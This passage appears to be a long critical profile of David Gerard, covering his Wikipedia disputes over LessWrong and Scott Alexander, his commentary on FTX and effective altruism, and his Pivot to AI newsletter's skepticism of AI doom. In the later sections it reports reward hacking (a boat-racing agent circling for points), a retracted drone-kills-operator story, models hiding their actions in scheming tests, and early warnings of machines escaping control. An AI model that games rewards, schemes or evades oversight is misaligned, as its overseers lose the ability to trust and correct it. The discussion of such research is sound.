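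Gerard's favourite example was Michael Anissimov, who had worked for years at Yudkowsky's institute and later became a prominent neoreactionary. Anissimov told TracingWoodgrains that he began volunteering there in about 2002, aged nineteen, and started to read Yarvin in 2008 or 2009. He said nothing about it to his colleagues because he feared damaging the institute and losing his friends. He spoke openly about his politics only after the institute let him go in 2012. He started a blog called MoreRight, which rationalists linked to at first but soon backed away from.

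Anissimov has a stake in how people see his past, but his account fits the public sequence of events. It shows that someone could absorb neoreaction while working at the centre of the rationalist community. It also suggests that he expected the people around him to reject neoreaction, and that most of them did.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought TracingWoodgrains had understated the connection. The commenter wrote that even if the two groups had once been separate, they no longer were, citing Manifest, a forecasting conference popular with rationalists, and Yarvin's afterparty. This is evidence that some people moved in both circles in 2024. It doesn't show how many guests agreed with Yarvin, and it can't justify what Gerard wrote about an internet forum in 2016. TechCrunch's passing remark was about right for that period. A separate section with no figures made a small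 minority look like a defining feature of the site.

### The dispute over Scott Alexander

In June 2020 Alexander announced that Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, was writing about his blog and intended to print his real name. Alexander, a psychiatrist who published under his first and middle names, asked Metz not to. He said that he had received death threats, that angry readers had called his workplace, and that patients should not know too much about their psychiatrist's life.

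Gerard had recommended some of Alexander's posts while he was active on LessWrong, but the two had fallen out by 2014, when Alexander accused him of repeated smears. The day after the announcement, Gerard started work on Wikipedia's article about Alexander, and he soon became its most active editor. He cut most of the material unrelated to the dispute with the newspaper and resisted citations to articles that took Alexander's side. When he could not remove a citation to one in the National Review, a conservative magazine, he searched it for the lines that made Alexander look worst and added those.

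Gerard also added an academic paper on AI safety that Alexander had published under his full name, and put it back each time somebody removed it. Wikipedia's policy is to leave out a name that its owner has tried to keep private. Hardly anyone had noticed the paper, and its main effect in the article would have been to print the name, though Gerard could point out that biographies often list their subjects' publications. TracingWoodgrains thinks printing the name was the purpose, and the timing and Gerard's persistence make it hard to think of a better explanation.

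By the time The New York Times published its article in February 2021, Alexander had left his job and revealed his own name. Gerard was delighted with the article, writing "i sent Metz SO MUCH material" and adding that he could see "the ghosts" of it in the text. He also said that he had urged Metz to use Alexander's real name. Metz may have found much of the same material independently, so it is unclear how much Gerard shaped the article. His remarks are still good evidence that he had taken sides in a dispute about a living person while editing Wikipedia's account of it.

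Gerard then kept criticism of the newspaper out of the Wikipedia article. When someone listed responses from The Hill, Reason, Quillette, the journalist Matthew Yglesias, the psychologist Steven Pinker and others, he answered that none of them was a reliable source. He was wrong about Reason, a libertarian magazine that Wikipedia's editors accept, although he had argued for treating it with "extreme caution" because of issues published nearly fifty years earlier. On RationalWiki he had written of the Huffington Post that "The truth is not in them", but on Wikipedia he defended it as a perfectly normal news organisation. The RationalWiki remark was a joke on a mocking website, not a formal rating, and other editors often agreed with his judgements. Still, his standards seem to have been stricter for publications whose politics he disliked.

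Other editors now argued that he had a conflict of interest. Gerard called this a bizarre claim and asked for examples of Wikipedia edits that proved it. That was the wrong test, since the rule expressly includes quarrels elsewhere. In a separate argument about effective altruism, he had offered a better defence, that an opponent of a fringe movement is not in the same position as its advocate. This is true when the subject is an idea, as when an astronomer edits the article on astrology, but it doesn't help an editor who has a long-running feud with the person in the article.

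Several editors defended him. One thought a conflict of interest of this kind had to be two-sided, another asked people to assume good faith, and a third pointed out that Wikipedia's sanctions exist to prevent harm, not to punish. TracingWoodgrains reports that the discussion seemed likely to end without a ban until Wugapodes, an uninvolved administrator, angrily asked how the community could only issue a warning when the conflict was "obvious to anyone with eyes".

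The ban is dated 7 March 2021 in Wikipedia's log of editing restrictions. It bars Gerard from editing "content related to Scott Siskind, broadly construed" (Siskind is Alexander's surname) and has no end date. It was still in force when the log was copied in May 2024. Under Wikipedia's banning policy, a topic ban normally covers discussion pages as well as articles, and any passage about the subject on other pages, so Gerard could not edit what the LessWrong article said about Alexander. TracingWoodgrains writes as if the ban had also ended Gerard's work on the rest of that article. A strict administrator might have read it that way, but the wording names only Siskind, and the editors who imposed the ban did not rule on whether the neoreaction section was fair.

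### The 2024 article and the resignation

TracingWoodgrains' *Reliable Sources* brought most of this history to a wider audience in 2024. He wrote it after Gerard boasted of giving The Guardian background for a critical article about a conference that TracingWoodgrains had attended. He told readers that he could not pretend to be neutral and had many friends among the rationalists. Gerard declined to comment, replying that he could not see it as a productive use of his time and that TracingWoodgrains could no doubt "cobble together something from the extant public records".

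TracingWoodgrains argues that Gerard had loved the early internet and felt that it had betrayed him. In his account, a turning point came in August 2013, when Gerard locked Wikipedia's article on the leaker Chelsea Manning under her new name during a fight over the title. The arbitrators responded by forbidding him to use his administrator's powers on pages about transgender people or issues, a restriction also listed in Wikipedia's editing restrictions. After that, TracingWoodgrains argues, Gerard stopped caring about fair process and made LessWrong a scapegoat for everything that had gone wrong online.

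The dates do not fit this explanation well. Gerard was already editing the basilisk article heavily and complaining about racists and sexists on LessWrong before the Manning dispute. TracingWoodgrains himself says the change may have come earlier.

Several LessWrong readers objected to this part of the article, though many readers there had no reason to like Gerard. The user mike_hawke found the article entertaining and worth publishing, but had to work to separate the facts from the "fun narrative", and called the style "a little too Dark Artsy". Another reader, who had argued with Gerard on Tumblr years earlier, had hoped to learn what drove him. This reader thought the account of his Wikipedia editing was thorough, but found him just as mystifying after reading it. TracingWoodgrains answered that he had marked his opinions as opinions, and that nobody would have read an hour of Wikipedia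 disputes without a story connecting them. He later accepted some of the criticism.

TracingWoodgrains had written that in 2009 Wikipedia's arbitrators took away Gerard's access to other editors' IP addresses because he had revealed private information about an Australian blogger. A reader who spent an hour following the links found that Gerard had published a mildly threatening email from the blogger, including its technical headers. In leaked messages, the arbitrators also complained that he had bragged about an old investigation and ignored earlier warnings about his tone. The reader wondered whether the offence was much more than immaturity. The arbitrators withdrew their decision after the Wikimedia Foundation's lawyer intervened.

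Readers also disagreed about how much Gerard was to blame. One argued that Wikipedia is designed to repeat whatever most academics and journalists think, so it will be wrong whenever they are, with or without him. Another replied that this assumes editors choose sources honestly, which the article had called into question. Wikipedia's article on LessWrong illustrates the second reader's concern. Academics and journalists had no consensus that neoreaction was central to the forum, and the section on it depended on one determined editor who knew the rules better than the people who objected.

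Gerard remained an administrator for four years after the topic ban. In July 2025 other editors opened a petition to recall him, and he resigned. The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported his resignation on 18 July. He gave up powers such as blocking users and locking pages, but his edits about LessWrong and Alexander had seldom depended on them, since almost any registered user could have made the same changes.

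## From FTX to Pivot to AI, 2023 to 2026

By 2021 Gerard was better known for attacking cryptocurrency than for attacking LessWrong. He credits Elizabeth Sandifer with getting him to start his first book, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017). In it Gerard treats the economics of Bitcoin as a conspiracy theory and calls initial coin offerings, in which start-ups sold the public digital tokens they had created, "magic beans and bubble machines". One chapter follows a song that the musician Imogen Heap sold through a blockchain, for total sales of $133.20. His second book, *Libra Shrugged* (2020), is about Facebook's attempt to create a currency, which failed in 2022. He liked to compare what promoters promised with what anyone had actually bought or built, and he later did the same with AI.

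### FTX and the effective altruists

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and found that much of the money was gone. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had sent billions of dollars to his trading firm, Alameda Research, which Caroline Ellison ran. Bankman-Fried and Ellison were both effective altruists, and FTX had become one of the movement's largest donors. In February 2023, Gerard wrote about the connection in *Ineffective altruism*.

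The post is kinder to the movement's members than the RationalWiki article he had started in 2014. He accepted the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people should help distant strangers as they would help neighbours, and thought it reasonable to measure what a charity achieves. Many effective altruists, he wrote, were "sincerely working their backsides off". He complained that the rationalists had more or less taken over the movement. In his account, it began as several groups, most of which wanted ordinary charity to do more per dollar. The group worried about AI did most of the organising, so the others could not dismiss its ideas even when those ideas embarrassed them.

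The Spectator's *The end is nigh* gives this some support. It calls Yudkowsky a key thinker behind the movement and its founders, and says his Harry Potter fan fiction inspired Ellison. But Gerard also wrote that Yudkowsky came up with the name "effective altruism". William MacAskill, one of the founders, has described choosing it by a vote in Oxford in 2011. Influence over the organisers also didn't mean control of the money. GiveWell alone directed roughly half a billion dollars in 2021, nearly all of it to health and poverty programmes in poor countries.

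Gerard described FTX's relation to the movement as affinity fraud, in which a con man wins people's trust by being, or seeming to be, one of them. Bankman-Fried and Ellison had worked hard to promote FTX to effective altruists, and one member noted in 2021 that the movement's funding was "highly tilted towards Facebook and FTX". When FTX failed, charities lost grants they had counted on and worried that the bankruptcy lawyers would demand earlier gifts back. Gerard thought Bankman-Fried had cheated the movement's honest members as badly as he had cheated FTX's creditors.

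The comparison to affinity fraud fits only in part. In an ordinary affinity fraud, members of the group hand over their savings, but effective altruists mostly received money from FTX, and its customers bore the losses. The movement gave Bankman-Fried a good reputation. Gerard also cites a report that trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism reviewed allegations about Bankman-Fried's business practices going back to 2018 and took no action.

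A few months later Gerard called Bankman-Fried and Ellison "true believers". If he was right, the better explanation is the one he raised at the end of the February post: people who think they are doing enormous good will excuse whatever they do to pay for it. Their sincerity would be worse for effective altruism, because a movement can disown an impostor more easily than a sincere member who took its reasoning too far.

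### "The same grift"

By June 2023, ChatGPT had been out for six months and investors were moving from cryptocurrency to AI. Castor and Gerard (2023), in *Crypto collapse?*, called AI the same grift as cryptocurrency, often run by the same grifters. Amy Castor is a journalist who had covered cryptocurrency with Gerard for years. One of their examples was Sequoia Capital, an investment firm that had published a glowing profile of Bankman-Fried, deleted it, and then filled its home page with material about AI.

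They made three arguments against AI doom. The technical one was that ChatGPT is "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete". It continues a text with likely words, without regard to whether they are true, so it makes up its right and wrong answers in the same way. They saw no reason to think that more data would make such a system think like a person. They wrote that an AI takeover was "not impossible", but that existing technology was not "within a million miles" of it.

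They argued that every doom scenario comes straight out of science fiction, usually from stories of slave revolts in which the slaves are robots. They traced these stories to the play *Rossum's Universal Robots* (1920) and arguably to *Frankenstein*. They wrote that the modern warnings began with Yudkowsky, and that his only achievements were raising money and finishing a popular fan novel. They stressed that he was sincere, not a charlatan, and thought this might be scarier.

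Castor and Gerard's political argument was that talk of doom distracts people from climate change and from what companies are doing to workers, and makes AI products sound powerful. The National Eating Disorders Association, for example, replaced its helpline workers with a chatbot four days after they formed a union, and the chatbot gave users harmful advice. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US senators that AI might threaten humanity's existence and proposed licences for large developers such as his own company. Castor and Gerard noted that nobody responded to his warning by shutting OpenAI down.

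The post is at its best where Castor and Gerard correctly say that a simulation in that week's news never happened. Journalists had reported that an AI-controlled military drone killed its operator in a simulation because the operator kept stopping it from earning points for destroying missile sites. Yudkowsky took this as the kind of thing he had warned about. But the Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the colonel who told the story had been describing a thought experiment.

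They also asked why anyone would program an AI that way. The answer is that programmers reward what they can measure, which may differ from what they want. In 2016, OpenAI's researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming that it would finish the race. Instead, it drove in circles, hitting the same targets, and outscored human players without finishing.

### The newsletter

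After three more posts in 2023, Castor and Gerard launched Pivot to AI as a newsletter on 22 June 2024. Stilgherrian, an Australian podcaster, introduced Gerard as its co-editor that October. He interviewed Gerard again in February 2026 for *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard*, where he wrote that Gerard "produces" Pivot to AI. The podcast edition of Pivot to AI names Gerard alone as its author.

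The newsletter appears every weekday, with a video and a podcast that usually last less than ten minutes, and Gerard asks for donations to support it. Most issues are about business and everyday failures, such as leaked data, invented legal citations and chatbots that annoy customers. Audience figures are scarce. On Castbox, one of many podcast apps, the show had 8 subscribers and 339 plays in April 2026, and MyPodcastData's *Pivot to AI* lists no recent place in the Apple or Spotify charts. Neither source counts people who read the newsletter or watch it on YouTube, so his audience could be much larger.

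### Autocomplete and the results of 2026

Gerard returned to the technical argument in June 2025 with a post titled "'Reasoning' AIs fail hard if they actually have to think", about a paper by researchers at Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, to test models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. Gerard's summary, preserved in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Pivot to AI*, was that they fail at "Anything outside their training." Critics of the paper soon found more mundane reasons for some of the failures. Some solutions were too long for the models to write out in full, and some puzzles had no solution.

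Later results are much harder to reconcile with his summary. The evaluation group METR rates each model by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks it completes about half the time. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.5 hours. The LessWrong post *AI 157 Burn the Boats* warned that the number was very noisy, but used it to tease people who had predicted two weeks earlier that progress would level off. The post was responding to such forecasts in general, not to Gerard.

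In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs establish that the permanent, a number calculated from a table of numbers, cannot be computed by any method in which the count of additions and multiplications grows only moderately with the table's size. The models could not have copied a proof from their training data, because nobody had found one. Both companies also supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step and rejects text that merely looks like a proof.

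"Autocomplete" still fairly describes one thing these models do, producing text a piece at a time, but little follows from that about what the text can contain. Castor and Gerard were closer to the truth about data, since developers got these results not just by training models on more of it but also by rewarding them for solving problems correctly.

Gerard's criticism of AI's reliability is better supported, since a model can be excellent at mathematics and still be easy to talk into a bad deal. When Stilgherrian interviewed him, they discussed what happens when chatbots run a business. One of Anthropic's models had run a vending machine at The Wall Street Journal for several weeks, where it lost hundreds of dollars, gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish.

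Strong capabilities don't establish that doom is likely either. A system that proves theorems need not have dangerous goals, or any means of acting on them. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's assessment supports Gerard's view that takeover was not imminent, but its reasoning also implies that the risk could grow as the models improve.

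The same distinction applies to his September 2025 post "OpenAI fights the evil scheming AI! — which doesn't exist yet". Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had just reported that in artificial tests, several models sometimes hid what they were doing. OpenAI had no evidence that models in public use were about to scheme in seriously harmful ways, so Gerard's title was roughly right about the dangerous kind. But it is a weak objection to the research, because the best time to study a dangerous fault is before it can do much damage.

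### Science fiction and Yudkowsky

Warnings that machines could escape human control are older than Yudkowsky. In a 1951 lecture Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

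Castor and Gerard still had a point about fiction. Turing referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, Wiener to the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, and Good remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction. But in the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, the enchanted broom keeps fetching water exactly as the apprentice ordered, and the trouble is that he can't stop it, not that it revolts.

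An idea's origin matters most to people who cannot judge the argument themselves. They may reasonably look at the record of the person making it, and Yudkowsky's is poor in places. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer also points out that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

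By 2023 readers did not have to rely on Yudkowsky alone for warnings about AI. That May, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the signatories' eminence as a reason to take the risk seriously. Castor and Gerard dismissed the signatories as past luminaries, venture capitalists and cranks. They also pointed out that the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the statement, got about 90% of its money from Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder. That is useful to know about the group, but it doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio agreed with the statement.

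In April 2026, after an attack on Altman's home, Gerard ran the headline "AI doomsday cultist throws Molotov at Sam Altman's house" in *Pivot to AI*. His listed sources included a police statement, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and his own RationalWiki article on Roko's basilisk. If the attacker acted out of fear of AI, the attack is evidence that this fear can be dangerous, but not evidence of whether it is justified.

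Other critics have addressed the reasoning directly. In *More Was Possible*, Collier, an effective altruist, complained that the book is full of examples that don't quite make sense and premises it never fully explains. Collier had hoped for a clear account of why experts are worried and was disappointed. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, raised an objection that applies regardless of who first thought of the idea. It counts against both Yudkowsky's near-certainty and any certainty that there is nothing to fear.

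### Who gains from talk of doom

Castor and Gerard's political argument works much better against Altman than against Yudkowsky. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, similarly complains in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?* that the heads of the four big American AI companies all say the technology is so dangerous that they have to build it themselves. Transformer's *Book Review* adds that Yudkowsky's warnings about the power of AI proved "intoxicating" as well as alarming. People can therefore warn sincerely about AI and still help to sell it.

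But Yudkowsky wants governments to stop companies like OpenAI from building more powerful models, and has said they should be willing to bomb data centres that break an international ban, which would be a strange way to sell AI. Gerard's claim, in both 2023 posts, that believers are supposed to give the institute all their money doesn't fit him either. In April 2022, the institute had announced a strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, on the grounds that humanity was not going to solve the problem.

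The record on regulation is also mixed. Altman asked the Senate for licences, but Castor and Gerard noted that at about the same time he was threatening to leave Europe over rules he disliked. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The next year, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose what it considered excessive AI regulation. If fear of doom were mainly a way to win favourable rules, these companies and investors would have had less reason to fight the people who were most afraid.

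The California bill also counts against the idea that worrying about doom distracts people from workers. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI, urged the governor to sign it. The programmer Fernando Borretti was once an optimist about AI. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti 2026) explains why he became extremely concerned, starting with economics and then turning to whether people could control the technology. Some distraction is possible because attention is limited, but people often worry about both.

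Gerard's complaints about employers don't depend on any of this. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that AI companies attract investors by promising that employers will replace workers with AI and split the saved wages with the AI companies. His argument could be true whether AI is harmless or deadly.

An April 2026 *Pivot to AI* post on Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on superintelligence, shows the strengths and limits of Gerard's approach. The headline called Suleyman an "AI doomsday crank", and the post contrasted his talk of superintelligence with the terms of use for Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, which described it as "for entertainment purposes only". The contrast is a good joke about marketing, but lawyers write such terms to protect a company from lawsuits, so they reveal little about what its engineers expect to build.

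### The bubble

Gerard has also predicted repeatedly that the AI boom will end badly. In their September 2023 post, *Pay no attention to the man behind the curtain*, he and Castor wrote that it was "time for another AI winter", meaning a collapse in funding and interest, and that the technology was "running out of steam". Both judgements were wrong. In August 2025 he made a more careful forecast, that a winter was approaching but the bubble would last until 2027. The boom was still under way in December 2026, which is consistent with this forecast, but it is too early to tell whether it will end in 2027.

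Some of his evidence for a bubble is strong. In April 2026 the shoe company Allbirds announced a move into AI computing and its shares rose by almost 600% before falling back. Gerard compared this to the Long Island Iced Tea Corp., which had renamed itself Long Blockchain in 2017. Other evidence is weaker than his headlines suggest. Also in April 2026, he reported that nobody wanted to buy OpenAI's shares from existing holders, but the Bloomberg story he cited also reported strong demand for Anthropic's, so it doesn't show that buyers had lost faith in AI.

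McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, gives him better support. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%, despite another year of heavy investment. The survey doesn't measure how large the gains were at the companies that had them, or show whether profits will arrive later. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that businesses everywhere are already getting rich from AI.

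None of this bears directly on AI doom, because a company can go bankrupt after building something dangerous. Investors in Britain's railways lost fortunes in the 1840s, but the trains still ran. In a general reply to critics of AI at the start of 2026, The Argument mocked the reasoning "I hate AI, therefore it is not going to be economically impactful", adding, "I wish that were how hating things worked". Gerard usually offers more evidence than that, but much of it concerns companies' finances.
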